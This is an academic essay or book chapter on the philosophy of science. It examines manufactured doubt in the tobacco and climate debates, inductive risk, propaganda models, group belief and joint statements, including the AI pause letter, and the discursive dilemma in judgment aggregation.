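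*Merchants of Doubt* also describes a program that the physicist Frederick Seitz directed for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds. Between 1979 and 1985 it gave scientists $45 million for research that might help the company in court. Some of the research the industry paid for was sound. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) gives the example of Wilhelm Hueper, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. The industry's committee supported Hueper because his work let it blame lung cancer on something other than smoking.

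It is hard to say how much the campaign delayed regulation. Smoking was part of everyday life, even for doctors and legislators, and the industry gave money to politicians, so regulation might have been slow even without the campaign.

Oreskes and Conway found some of the same people, including Seitz, disputing the evidence on acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* (Biddle and Leuschner, 2015) describes how this kind of dissent harmed climate researchers. In 1998 and 1999 Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published the "hockey stick" graph, which shows temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere rising sharply in the twentieth century after centuries of little change. Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither of them a climate scientist, argued in 2003 that the data were bad, but they had used an incorrect version of the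 data. In 2005 they argued that the graph's shape came from a statistical choice. Biddle and Leuschner reply that McIntyre and McKitrick's own analysis discarded a real warming pattern as noise.

Senator James Inhofe used the first of these papers to oppose a 2003 climate bill. In 2005 Representative Joe Barton sent Mann a letter demanding his funding sources, computer code and research history. Barton implied that he could compel an answer. He couldn't, but Mann still had to find a lawyer and spend time on a reply. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences then examined the graph and supported its main findings, with less confidence about the period before 1600. It agreed with the critics that one of the statistical methods was flawed, but thought the flaw had little effect on the result.

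Biddle and Leuschner identify two ways dissent can damage science. Researchers lose time answering the same objections repeatedly, and others may avoid a topic or understate their conclusions for fear of attack. The first is easy to document. As evidence of the second, they cite studies finding that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has tended to underestimate emissions and sea-level rise, and a scientist who told Oreskes and Conway that she felt more "secure" with conservative estimates. This evidence is suggestive, but scientists are trained to avoid false alarms and might have been cautious without any attacks.

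### Who pays for a mistake

Biddle and Leuschner base their account of harmful dissent on inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that the amount of evidence scientists should require depends on how bad a mistake would be.

Take bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Suppose that restricting it would cost *a* if it is safe, and that allowing it would cost *b* if it is harmful. A regulator who wants to minimize the expected cost should restrict it when the probability of harm is above

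*a* / (*a* + *b*)

If *b* is nine times *a*, the threshold for acting is a probability of 10%. But the manufacturer bears most of *a* and the public bears most of *b*. A manufacturer that counted *b* as a ninth of *a* would set the threshold at 90%.

These priorities can also affect the design of a study. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses of bisphenol A found a link with harm, but none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to estrogen, although bisphenol A is toxic because it resembles estrogen. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt calls these studies biased because they broke a standard of toxicology, that test animals should be sensitive to the kind of substance being tested. He doesn't call them biased just for favoring one kind of error, since every experimenter has to balance false alarms against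 missed harms.

Biddle and Leuschner conclude that dissent from a hypothesis damages inquiry if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established standards.
3. The research avoids "producer risks", the losses to industry if people wrongly accept the hypothesis, at the expense of "public risks", the losses to everyone else if people wrongly reject it.
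4. The two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

Only the second condition is about the quality of the research. The others matter because bad research does little damage to science unless somebody powerful has a use for it. A sloppy paper disputing Einstein's claim that simultaneity is relative would not lead to hearings in Congress, and physicists could ignore it.

None of the conditions concerns the dissenter's motives. Biddle and Leuschner don't think wanting a particular result makes research bad, since scientists in Kuhn's account usually know what result they expect, and those who seek prizes in Kitcher's account do useful work for selfish reasons. Research done *only* for money or politics is probably harmful, but outsiders can rarely prove that a scientist has no other motive. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, once offered $10,000 to scientists whose results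 contradicted a climate panel report. This worries Biddle and Leuschner because, under current conditions, the offer was likely to attract skewed research that others would use against climate scientists.

### Can any test spare the useful critics?

In *The Fight Against Doubt*, the philosophers de Melo-Martín and Intemann argue that every proposed test for harmful dissent would also flag dissent that science needs. Furman's review gives some of their examples. A rule against financial interests would exclude Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety who has investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, a former chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change who invested in alternative energy. Tests of good faith or scientific credentials have similar problems.

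People can also misapply a reasonable test. Michael Siegel, a tobacco control researcher, testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities, then criticized anti-smoking groups for exaggerating the immediate effects of secondhand smoke on the heart. Siegel writes in *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects* that colleagues accused him of taking tobacco money and that a policy discussion list expelled him. *Merchants of Doubt* gave people good reason to suspect critics of this kind of research, and that suspicion could easily fall on someone like Siegel.

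In 2021 Miller replied to de Melo-Martín and Intemann with three conditions. He argues that dissent is inappropriate when the process that generated it is politically illegitimate, when it imposes an unjust distribution of inductive risks, and when it uses evidence thresholds outside the accepted range. He combines these with his approach to consensus, so a policymaker would also ask whether knowledge best explains the dissent.

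South Africa's dispute over AIDS shows how far these accounts differ. A few scientists, notably the biologist Peter Duesberg, denied that HIV causes AIDS. President Thabo Mbeki distrusted mainstream researchers, whom he suspected of at least implicit racism, and consulted the dissenters. Furman puts the avoidable deaths that followed at 330,000.

The case meets Biddle and Leuschner's first condition and, most virologists would say, the second. It doesn't meet the other two, because either kind of error would mainly harm patients. If HIV had been harmless, patients would have taken toxic drugs for nothing while the drug companies profited. Biddle and Leuschner offer their conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so their account leaves open whether the denialists' dissent was damaging.

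Two later proposals do better here. Paetkau (2024), in *Inductive risk and epistemically detrimental dissent in policy-relevant science*, treats the four conditions as matters of degree and weighs them together, so a very high score on the first two could be enough for dissent to count as detrimental. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* reduces the account to two factors, skewed science and effective spread to the public. By that test, Duesberg's dissent became much more harmful once a president adopted it, which seems right.

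The denialists' dissent meets some of Miller's conditions more clearly than others. The denialists rejected evidence that would have satisfied researchers about most other viruses, and patients who had no say bore the risk. It is harder to call the process politically illegitimate, since Duesberg was a university scientist stating his own view and an elected president chose to listen. Someone who requires all three conditions probably could not classify this dissent as damaging.

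De Melo-Martín and Intemann would look at Mbeki's distrust instead. They think a society can tolerate a lot of bad dissent if people trust its scientists, and Furman agrees that the dissent in this case would have been irrelevant without the distrust. That may be true, but the distrust might also have done less damage if Mbeki had found no credentialed scientists to support him. Every account also has the problem that somebody must decide what counts as skewed research or an acceptable threshold, and the people best able to decide are usually the experts whom the dissenters are criticizing.

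### Models of propaganda

Zollman's simulated doctors all report their findings honestly. In *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents*, Holman and Bruner (2015) add a researcher whose methods consistently favor the worse option and never change. They find that one such researcher can prevent the community from ever converging on the truth.

Suppose the old drug works 50% of the time and the new one 55%, but the biased researcher's methods make the new one appear to work 40% of the time. A doctor who combines their own results with an equal number from the biased researcher sees a success rate of 47.5% and goes back to the old drug. If three honest colleagues share equally large samples too, the combined rate is 52%, and the doctor keeps using the new drug, although the estimate will never reach 55% however long they all continue. Because honest results dilute the biased ones in this way,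 Holman and Bruner, unlike Zollman, find that scientists do best when they are highly connected. Large studies also help in their model, because they make a biased result look so unlikely that the others can learn to ignore it.

A company can get this effect without corrupting anyone. Holman and Bruner later described "industrial selection", in which a company gives more money to scientists whose methods already favor its product. Some heart drugs looked successful in industry-funded studies that measured irregular heartbeats, but later studies that counted deaths showed that the drugs were killing patients.

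Weatherall and colleagues model how a propagandist can mislead policymakers without influencing the scientists. The policymakers start out doubting a new drug and hear directly from some of the scientists studying it. The propagandist sees every study and, without faking any results, passes on only those in which the new drug happened to do badly. In many of the simulations, the scientists correctly agreed that the new drug was better while the policymakers became nearly certain that it was worse.

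Small studies produce many misleading results by chance, and the propagandist can pass these on. If twenty scientists each give the new drug, which has a 55% success rate, to ten patients, each has about a 26% chance of seeing fewer than five recoveries. About five of the twenty studies will therefore wrongly suggest that the new drug is worse. Suppose a policymaker hears from two of the scientists and from the propagandist, and thinks the new drug's success rate is either 55% or 45%. By Bayes' rule, the policymaker's odds that the new drug is better fall by a factor of about 16 in a typical round. The odds would rise only if the policymaker heard directly from at least 16 of the twenty scientists. With 1,000 patients per study, fewer than one study in a thousand would mislead, and the propagandist would usually have nothing to send.

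A propagandist who runs experiments can mislead most by making them as small as possible. One study of a thousand patients would almost certainly favor the new drug, but a thousand studies of one patient each would yield about 450 in which the drug failed, and the propagandist could publish only those. Selecting from other people's work is cheaper and harder to detect, though, and having more scientists can make it easier, since there are more results that are misleading by chance to choose from.

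These policymakers are rather gullible, since they take the propagandist's selection of studies at face value and count a study twice if they hear about it from two sources. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence but the pattern remained. Real officials may discount an industry pamphlet, but the industry has often had respected scientists present its case.

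Slow agreement protects Zollman's scientists from error, but in this model it also helps the propagandist, because scientists who haven't yet agreed keep producing new results for the propagandist to select from. If the propagandist is winning, the public is better off when scientists agree quickly.

### Stubbornness that never ends

The stubbornness that helps researchers save a good theory from a run of bad luck can also delay a correct consensus. Suppose a doctor expects a new drug to work only 40% of the time, as firmly as if 2,000 of 5,000 patients had recovered. If the real success rate is 55%, this doctor needs to see 10,000 patients before their estimate reaches 50%. A doctor whose conviction is a hundred times as firm needs to see a million, and an intransigently biased agent never reaches 50%.

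It matters whether stubborn dissenters keep testing honestly and whether any feasible amount of evidence would change their minds. Most opponents of continental drift gave in when the sea-floor data arrived, but the tobacco companies already had the evidence that smoking was harmful and kept disputing it. A chair could ask dissenters to say in advance what result would change their minds, though they can always find fault with the result when it comes.

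### When a community may stop answering

In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014), de Melo-Martín and Intemann call it "misguided and dangerous" to target dissent as an obstacle to policy. Nash, in *In defense of “targeting” some dissent about science*, replies that leaving dissent alone can also be misguided and dangerous, and that targeting it is sometimes the best option overall. Whether targeting is justified surely depends on what it involves. Declining to write yet another reply to the same argument does its author little harm, but expelling someone like Siegel from a discussion can deprive a field of a criticism it needed.

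A rough calculation can help a research team decide whether to answer an objection. Suppose an answer takes the team two weeks, and catching a real error would save the field 200 weeks of wasted work. The team should answer if there is more than a 1% chance that the objection reveals such an error. A competent statistician's first objection to the hockey stick graph would easily exceed that threshold. If the same objection were raised again after an independent committee had checked it, it probably wouldn't, unless it came with new data or a new argument.

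Silence is harder to justify outside the journals. Biddle and Leuschner think climate scientists should answer even baseless objections when politicians and major newspapers take them up, because the public may otherwise act on them. But Aird (2025) warns in *On the Perils of Engaging* that public engagement with denial carries risks for onlookers. Scientists can avoid some of the repetition by pointing to a standing answer, such as the academy's report on the graph, though that report didn't stop Barton from holding hearings.

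When institutions protect dissent on principle, interested parties can exploit that protection. From 1949 to 1987, the US Federal Communications Commission required broadcasters to cover controversial issues in a balanced way, which in practice meant giving each side roughly equal time. Oreskes and Conway argue that the tobacco industry used this rule to get its science on the air. Weatherall and colleagues simulated a journalist who reported one result for each side in every round. The simulated policymakers still moved toward the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist reported every result or picked two at random.

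An institution can protect a dissenter's right to speak without promising equal space or endless replies. It could publish a minority report alongside the vote, require both sides to disclose their funding and release all their results, and reopen a settled objection only for new evidence or a new argument. People from outside the dispute should decide what counts as new, since the majority has an interest in saying that nothing is. Siegel could have met all these requirements. They would have been awkward for the tobacco committee, but they would not have stopped it from mailing its pamphlet to doctors.

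## What a joint statement shows about its signers' beliefs

The tobacco committee's pamphlet gave doctors the industry's official position, which wasn't necessarily what its executives believed. An honest panel can also publish a view that its members don't hold. Suppose three experts estimate how many deaths a screening test prevents for every 10,000 people who take it, and their answers are 2, 5 and 14. The ministry wants one number, so they agree to report the average, 7, even though none of them thinks that is the answer.

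The philosopher Anthony Quinton held the summative view of group belief, that a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members do. On this view, this panel has no belief about the number. Margaret Gilbert, whose account of joint acceptance Beatty and Moore adapted, thinks it can have one. In *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, Gilbert and Pilchman give an example in which Joe says "Lovely day!" to Karen to be pleasant, and she agrees for the same reason. When Fred complains about the weather, Karen can correctly tell him, "We think it's a lovely day," whatever she and Joe privately think.

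Gilbert's explanation is that Joe and Karen have made a joint commitment to believe this "as a body". When speaking for the pair, each must act as if the two were a single believer. People form a joint commitment by openly expressing their readiness to be bound by it, and normally none of them can cancel it alone. Someone who decides on their own to go to the store can change their mind, but the three experts now owe one another support for the figure of 7. The third expert may still say, "Personally, I think it's 14," but if she gives 14 as the panel's answer, the other two have standing to rebuke her.

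### Whether joint commitment slows science down

Gilbert argued in 2000 that these obligations hold back scientific change. Andersen (2017), in *Community Beliefs and Scientific Change*, reports Gilbert's view that a joint commitment could discourage scientists from pursuing their doubts and incline them to ignore contrary evidence. Those who break it risk rebuke or even ostracism. Gaboardi (2025), in *Collective Beliefs and the Nature of Scientific Knowledge*, adds from Gilbert's account that members might also comply because their own projects may depend on the group, which open disagreement could break up. Outsiders have made few or no such commitments, which would explain why they so often bring new ideas into a field.

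Weatherall and Gilbert (2015), in *Collective Belief, Kuhn, and the String Theory Community*, argue that joint commitment explains several features the physicist Lee Smolin described in the community of physicists working on string theory, a proposed fundamental theory of physics. But the wish to match one's colleagues, which Weatherall later modeled with O'Connor, could produce much the same behavior even if the physicists had no obligations to one another.

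Andersen has a simpler explanation for the success of outsiders. Scientists are trained to see problems in a certain way, so someone trained differently has an advantage when a problem needs a different approach. Andersen also doubts that whole fields often make joint commitments. Scientists regularly speak for a research team but rarely for their entire community. By the time a field treats an important claim as established, most of its members already believe it, so they have little reason to promise one another to uphold it. Much of their work then relies on the claim, so they would resist contrary evidence even without a joint commitment, and any extra resistance from one would be hard to detect.

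If joint commitments are as common as Gilbert thinks, the norm that scientists should share contrary evidence would also be a joint commitment. A scientist who found such evidence would have to break one commitment or the other, and the account gives no reason to think it would be the norm of sharing.

Gaboardi accepts that commitment makes scientists conservative but denies that this is bad for science overall. Gaboardi, following Kuhn, argues that commitment also lets researchers study narrow problems in enough depth to find a paradigm's anomalies.

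Andersen accepts that a consensus conference can commit a whole field to its conclusions. The 1994 NIH panel on ulcers heard 22 researchers with different points of view, and Andersen thinks the wider community tacitly let the panel's conclusions stand as its own. But the panel called its statement a "snapshot in time", so nobody had promised to defend it against later evidence. Any committee worried about Gilbert's problem could easily use the same phrase.

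### Belief or acceptance

Several philosophers agree that Gilbert has described something real but deny that it is belief. Wray (2001) argues in *Collective belief and acceptance* that groups adopt these views as a means to their goals, so the views are a kind of acceptance. Anthonie Meijers and Raimo Tuomela also classify Gilbert's cases as acceptance. On the usual distinction, people can choose what to accept but not what to believe.

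The case of the screening panel seems to support these critics. The three experts chose 7 because the ministry wanted a single number. If the ministry asked for a range next year, they would drop 7 without having learned anything new. Wray points out that if we call such views beliefs, groups will seem to change their beliefs for irrelevant reasons and so appear irrational.

Gilbert and Pilchman reply with an example about six strangers on a train. One says it's too stuffy, and the others murmur their agreement. In Gilbert's view they become a group only by agreeing, so there was no group beforehand that could have chosen the view. Whoever accepts a view must choose it, so the group can't have accepted this one. Gilbert and Pilchman also warn that distinctions worked out for individuals may not carry over to groups.

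The train example may show that some group views arise without a group decision, but an expert panel exists before its report does and usually has a procedure for deciding what the report will say. Acceptance therefore seems the better description of most joint statements. If so, a joint statement is evidence of what its signers found it useful to say together, and a reader would need other evidence to learn what each of them believes.

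### Groups that lie and scientists who don't believe their papers

Jennifer Lackey, in *Group Belief*, tests accounts like Gilbert's against cases of lying and bluffing. A post from Oxford University Press sets out her main example, a hypothetical in which every director of the tobacco company Philip Morris believes the evidence that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer. Because so much money is at stake, they jointly accept the official position that it does neither, and the company repeats this in its advertisements. Most people would call that a lie. But if joint acceptance is enough for group belief, the company believes what it is saying, so it isn't lying.

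*Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021) sets out Lackey's own account, on which a group believes a claim if and only if two conditions hold. A significant percentage of its operative members, roughly those who have a say in its decisions, must believe the claim, and their combined reasons must not be substantively incoherent. The imagined directors fail the first condition, so the company is lying. The three screening experts fail it too, though they need not be lying if they explain that 7 is an average.

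Schwengerer (2022) argues in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief* that Lackey's cases are not decisive. Even if he is right about group belief, Lackey's example is a problem for anyone reading a joint statement, because the directors' vote would look the same from outside whether or not they were sincere.

Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, argue that scientists don't have to believe what they publish under their own names. Philosophers have proposed that people should assert only what is true, or what they have good reason to believe, or what they do believe. Dang and Bright hold that the main result of a scientific paper may properly break all of these rules. They use the early work of the physicist William H. Bragg to show that successful science has broken them.

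Publishing a case for something one doubts could be sensible. Kitcher's lone worker on method B doubts the method, but publishing the best case for it lets others test it. A rule against publishing what one doubts would keep such papers out of the journals.

This defense works best when the readers are other researchers, who know that a paper is a contribution to an argument. It is much weaker for advice to a ministry, whose officials will act on the answer and can't easily test it. The boundary between the two cases isn't sharp, though. In Nautilus, Dang and Bright cite face mask studies during the COVID-19 pandemic, which scientists used to debate policy almost as soon as they appeared.

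### The geneticists and the safe dose of radiation

In the mid-1950s, geneticists and officials of the US Atomic Energy Commission were making conflicting public statements about fallout from nuclear tests. The National Academy of Sciences set up a panel, mostly of geneticists, to recommend a maximum acceptable dose of radiation. *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (Beatty 2006) examines how the panel's members weighed the advantages of presenting a consensus against those of accurately reporting their disagreements.

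The panel agreed that radiation causes harmful mutations and that people can pass them on to their children. It recommended giving up the assumption that doses below some threshold are harmless and assuming instead that harm is proportional to dose. It also recommended that people's reproductive organs receive, on average, no more than 10 roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure) from artificial sources by age 30.

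The members disagreed about how much harm a given dose would do. *Cancer risk assessment foundation unraveling* (2015) reports that they individually estimated how many children would be affected over the next one to ten generations. As noted earlier, these estimates differed more than a thousandfold while the panel announced fundamental agreement. Geneticists also disagreed more deeply about mutation itself. Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations, thought that nearly every mutation was a burden on later generations, while others thought that genetic variety could benefit a population.

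If two members' estimates differed a thousandfold, a dose that one expected to harm 100 children would harm 100,000 by the other's estimate. Both could sincerely agree that doses should be as low as possible, but it is hard to see how both could have used their own figures to arrive at a limit of 10 roentgens, rather than 1 or 100. The government had to weigh the harm against the gains it hoped for from nuclear tests and nuclear power, so the size of the disagreement was among the most useful things the panel could have reported.

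In passages reprinted in *Masking Expert Disagreement*, Beatty considers two reasons for a committee to hide its disagreements. The first is paternalistic. The public might do better with one clear message, just as some people think children do better when their parents settle their differences in private and give the same advice. The second is that experts who openly dispute one another's knowledge may lead the public to wonder whether any of them know enough to help. This was a real risk for atomic scientists, who *Time* complained in the same era seemed to the public to be "talking in discordant tongues".

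The first reason is weak because governments and voters, unlike children, have to make the decision themselves. The second is harder to dismiss, but Beatty points out that experts can also protect their standing by appealing to their record on earlier public questions. Only experts with no record, or a poor one, would then need to hide their disagreements. *Masking Expert Disagreement* asks whether the public may infer that experts who keep quiet about their differences have a poor record or know less than they pretend. That inference would work only if some committees reported their splits. If every committee presents a united view, readers can't tell the confident committees from the divided ones.

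The 2015 paper goes much further than Beatty and accuses the panel of falsifying the research record. Marsili (2023), in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, argues that an account of group speech should separate lying from misleading. If "fundamental agreement" meant agreement that radiation does genetic harm at any dose, the claim was true but still misled any reader who took it to cover the amount of harm. Dellsén cites Beatty's study as a documented case of scientists reaching a consensus for reasons other than the evidence. A minority report, or just a table of the estimates, would have let readers separate what the panel knew from what it had settled on.

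### What signers of the pause letter believed

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, published an open letter. It called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) report that the letter received more than 50,000 signatures within two months. They also asked some of the earliest signers, whom the institute had approached personally before publication, why they had signed.

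Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 people, including the first hundred signers with public email addresses and nearly every early signer connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 of the contributors. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signer expected one. A large majority did not foresee the catastrophe that parts of the letter warned about. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line", and another signer hadn't read the whole letter.

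The signers agreed that AI development was moving too fast, but their reasons varied widely. They included misinformation, fraud, job losses and people's emotional attachment to chatbots. A few signers, such as the software researcher James Koppel, worried most about threats to humanity's survival.

Most had signed because of the effect they hoped the letter would have. The roboticist Alan Winfield wanted to reach regulators, who he thought could do more than a thousand signatures could. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. Others wanted the public to pay attention. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist, said he had weighed up the document and found that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

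These answers are good evidence that people can sign the same letter for very different reasons, but poor evidence of how common each reason was. If "a large majority" means 30 of the 37 contributors, the share of all 143 people emailed who did not foresee a catastrophe could be anywhere from 21% to 95%, because nobody knows the views of the other 106. People who disagreed with the letter may also have been especially keen to explain themselves.

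The signers don't fit Gilbert's account well. They publicly signed a shared text, yet within two months several told interviewers, by name, that they disagreed with much of it. Gilbert could reply that they were speaking personally, which her account allows. But it seems more likely that most never took on any obligation to the other signers. They also didn't have the kind of discussion that Beatty and Moore require. A panel member who dislikes a sentence can argue for changing it, whereas most people asked to sign an open letter can only sign or decline.

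### What a signature count can show

Later organizers used much shorter texts. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a single sentence about the risk of extinction from AI. Its signers included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at essentially all mental tasks. Hinton and Bengio signed that too, as did public figures as different as Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

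| Statement | What it called for | What a signer could still doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | That developers would pause, or that AI threatens humanity's survival |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war | That extinction is likely, or that any particular policy would prevent it |
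| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support | That superintelligence is close, or that extinction is the main danger |

The extinction statement is shorter than the pause letter and gives people less to disagree with, so a signature on it is better evidence that the signer believes what it says. But it also commits its signers to less. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it as sincerely as someone who puts the chance at 50%. The signature count would not show that difference, much as the phrase "fundamental agreement" hid the geneticists' estimates.

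The superintelligence statement is also ambiguous because it makes scientific consensus a condition for lifting the ban without saying how many scientists must agree. One signer might be satisfied with 80% of researchers, while another might require near-unanimity.

The number of signatures on a statement also doesn't show what share of a field agrees with it. A thousand names on a petition against evolution are little evidence of what biologists believe. The same is true of 50,000 names on a letter about AI and what AI researchers believe, even if the reader agrees with the letter. Many signers may work in other fields. Organizers also choose whom to approach, and they have no reason to start with people who are likely to refuse.

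People who don't sign are just as easy to misread. Suppose organizers invite 1,000 researchers, of whom 600 share the concern in the statement. Of those 600, 30% sign, and 5% of the other 400 sign anyway, perhaps because they like the effects they expect it to have. The statement then has 200 signatures, and 90% of the signers share the concern. But 420 of the 800 people who didn't sign, just over half, share it too. Those 420 may have disliked the remedy, the wording or the other names on the list, or not read the invitation. The same 200 signatures could also come from a group in which only 200 people share the concern and all of them sign.

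When the head of an AI company signs a warning about extinction, one reader may see an admission against the company's interest, and another may see a strategic advertisement for how powerful its products are. The signature is consistent with both readings. It would be stronger evidence of sincere worry if the signer also gave something up, such as a profitable product.

A joint statement can still refute the claim that no serious researcher is worried about AI, since that takes only a few eminent signers who meant what they signed. Readers could learn more if organizers published how many people they invited and how many declined. Organizers could also break the text into separate claims and let each signer mark the ones they believe. Vardi could then have supported a slower pace of development without appearing to endorse the rest of the letter.

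## When majorities on the reasons and on the conclusion conflict

When signers mark each claim they believe, the majorities on related claims sometimes contradict one another. Suppose three specialists agree that a screening test saves lives if and only if it finds dangerous tumors early (P) and treating those tumors early prevents deaths (Q). They vote as follows.

| | P: the test finds tumors early | Q: early treatment prevents deaths | P and Q: the test saves lives |
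|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them, a conflict called the discursive dilemma. Premise-based aggregation takes the majority view on P and on Q and derives the conclusion, so the panel says yes. Conclusion-based aggregation counts only the votes on the conclusion, shown in the last column, so the panel says no.

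Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts where several judges must decide both whether a contract was valid and whether someone broke it. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a more extreme case. Three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They would give it up only if the danger is serious, the guard works and they can bear the loss. Each worker rejects a different one of these reasons, so every reason has a two-to-one majority, yet all three workers oppose giving up the rise.

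### Why no voting rule avoids the problem

List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. If two or more people judge P, Q, "P and Q" and its negation, no rule for combining their judgments can meet all six of these conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | What a panel could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every combination of judgments that individually rational members might hold | Rely on discussion to bring members' views into a pattern that causes no conflict |
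| Anonymity | The result stays the same if members swap their sets of judgments | Let the chair decide |
| Systematicity | The result on each claim depends only on who accepts that claim, and in the same way for every claim | Vote on the premises and derive the conclusion |
| Completeness | The group accepts either each claim or its negation | Say nothing about claims without very broad support |
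| Consistency | The group never accepts both a claim and its negation | Publish a contradiction |
| Deductive closure | The group accepts whatever follows from the claims it accepts | Accept P and accept Q, but not "P and Q" |

The voting table is enough to prove the result for three people. P, Q and the negation of "P and Q" each have two supporters. Anonymity means it doesn't matter which two, and systematicity means claims with equal support get equal treatment, so the panel must accept all three claims or none. If it accepts all three, it must also accept "P and Q" by deductive closure, despite having accepted its negation. If it accepts none, it must accept "P and Q" by completeness, and then P by deductive closure, but it didn't accept P. For a larger odd number of people, List and Pettit add pairs who cancel out, one accepting both premises and the other rejecting both. An even number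 can split equally over "P and Q", and the rule must then treat that claim and its negation alike.

A panel therefore has to give something up. Discussion helps if it leaves the members in a suitable order. Suppose an odd number of experts can be lined up so that, for every claim, all who accept it are on one side of all who reject it. The middle expert then agrees with the majority on every claim, so the majority's views are as consistent as that expert's. Agreeing on a single issue prevents voting cycles in a similar way. But a chair can't guarantee such an order, and pressing experts into it would make their agreement less informative.

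Letting the chair decide guarantees consistency but can waste what the other members know. A milder version gives the chair this power only when the majorities conflict.

Requiring more than a simple majority also prevents contradictions, but it can leave questions unanswered. With three claims to vote on, a threshold above two thirds is enough. Nobody can consistently accept more than two of P, Q and the negation of "P and Q", so twelve specialists can cast at most 24 votes for the three claims. Accepting all three would take 27 votes, nine for each. Under this rule, a panel that split eight to four on whether the test saves lives would have no answer for the ministry.

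List and Pettit find it unattractive to give up consistency or deductive closure, and a ministry would surely agree. Officials couldn't act on a report that the test finds tumors early and that early treatment prevents deaths, but that the test does not save lives.

That leaves the premise-based procedure, which gives up systematicity. Its weakness is that the members must agree on which claims are the premises. Expert 2 may have started from a large trial in which screened people died as often as unscreened people, and inferred that something must be wrong with the treatment. For this expert, the conclusion is the best-supported of the three claims, and the members would ignore the trial if they derived the conclusion from a vote on the other two.

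### Which procedure finds the truth more often

Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, compare the procedures with a model based on Condorcet's theorem about majorities. Suppose that each of three experts has a 70% chance of being right about each premise, and that all their judgments are independent. The majority is right about a given premise with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

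If both premises are true, premise-based voting reaches the right conclusion only when a majority is right about each, and the probability of that is 0.784², or 61%. Under conclusion-based voting, each expert accepts the true conclusion with probability 0.7², or 0.49. The probability that at least two of the three accept it is 0.49³ + 3 × 0.49² × 0.51, or 49%.

If both premises are false, premise-based voting fails only when a majority is wrong about each one. This has probability 0.216², so premise-based voting is right 95% of the time. Each expert wrongly accepts the conclusion with probability 0.3², or 0.09. At least two experts do so about 2% of the time, so conclusion-based voting is right 98% of the time. The same method gives the figures for one true premise and one false one.

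| Which premises are true | Premise-based voting is right | Conclusion-based voting is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 61% | 49% |
| One | 83% | 89% |
| Neither | 95% | 98% |

Conclusion-based voting is more cautious, because an expert who doubts even one premise rejects the conclusion. It therefore accepts fewer false conclusions but rejects more true ones. If each premise independently has a 50% chance of being true, both procedures reach the correct conclusion about 81% of the time. At 70%, premise-based voting is correct 74% of the time and conclusion-based voting 70%. At 30%, the figures are 87% and 89%. Bovens and Rabinowicz find that premise-based voting does better in most settings, but that small panels, less reliable experts and less probable premises favor conclusion-based voting.

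More experts help premise-based voting a great deal. A group of 101 almost always accepts a true conclusion if it votes on the premises, but only about 42% of the time if it votes on the conclusion, which is less often than a group of three. An expert accepts a true conclusion with probability *p*², where *p* is the chance of being right about one premise, and *p*² exceeds one half only if *p* is above about 71%. Below that level, most experts in a large group will reject a true conclusion because they are wrong about at least one premise.

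A panel can also be right by luck. If both premises are false, a panel that wrongly accepts P but correctly rejects Q still correctly rejects the conclusion. If we count only cases in which the panel is right about both premises, premise-based voting succeeds 61% of the time in every row of the table. The nearest equivalent for conclusion-based voting is a majority of experts who each got both premises right, which happens 49% of the time. So when both premises are false, about half of conclusion-based voting's 98% success rate is due to luck.

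Hartmann and Sprenger (2012), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, point out that reasons sometimes hardly matter. A city council that rejects a new harbor as unprofitable has still decided correctly if the harbor would have made money but ruined a marine reserve. But the reasons do matter to a health ministry. If the panel blames the scanner, the ministry may buy a better one, which won't save any lives if the real problem is that early treatment doesn't work.

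Hartmann and Sprenger also think Bovens and Rabinowicz's comparison on reasons was unfair, because it counted a failure whenever no majority of the experts agreed on every premise. A fairer alternative picks the set of answers with the most supporters and lets one designated member break ties. In the example with three experts, this rule gets both premises right about 57% of the time, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

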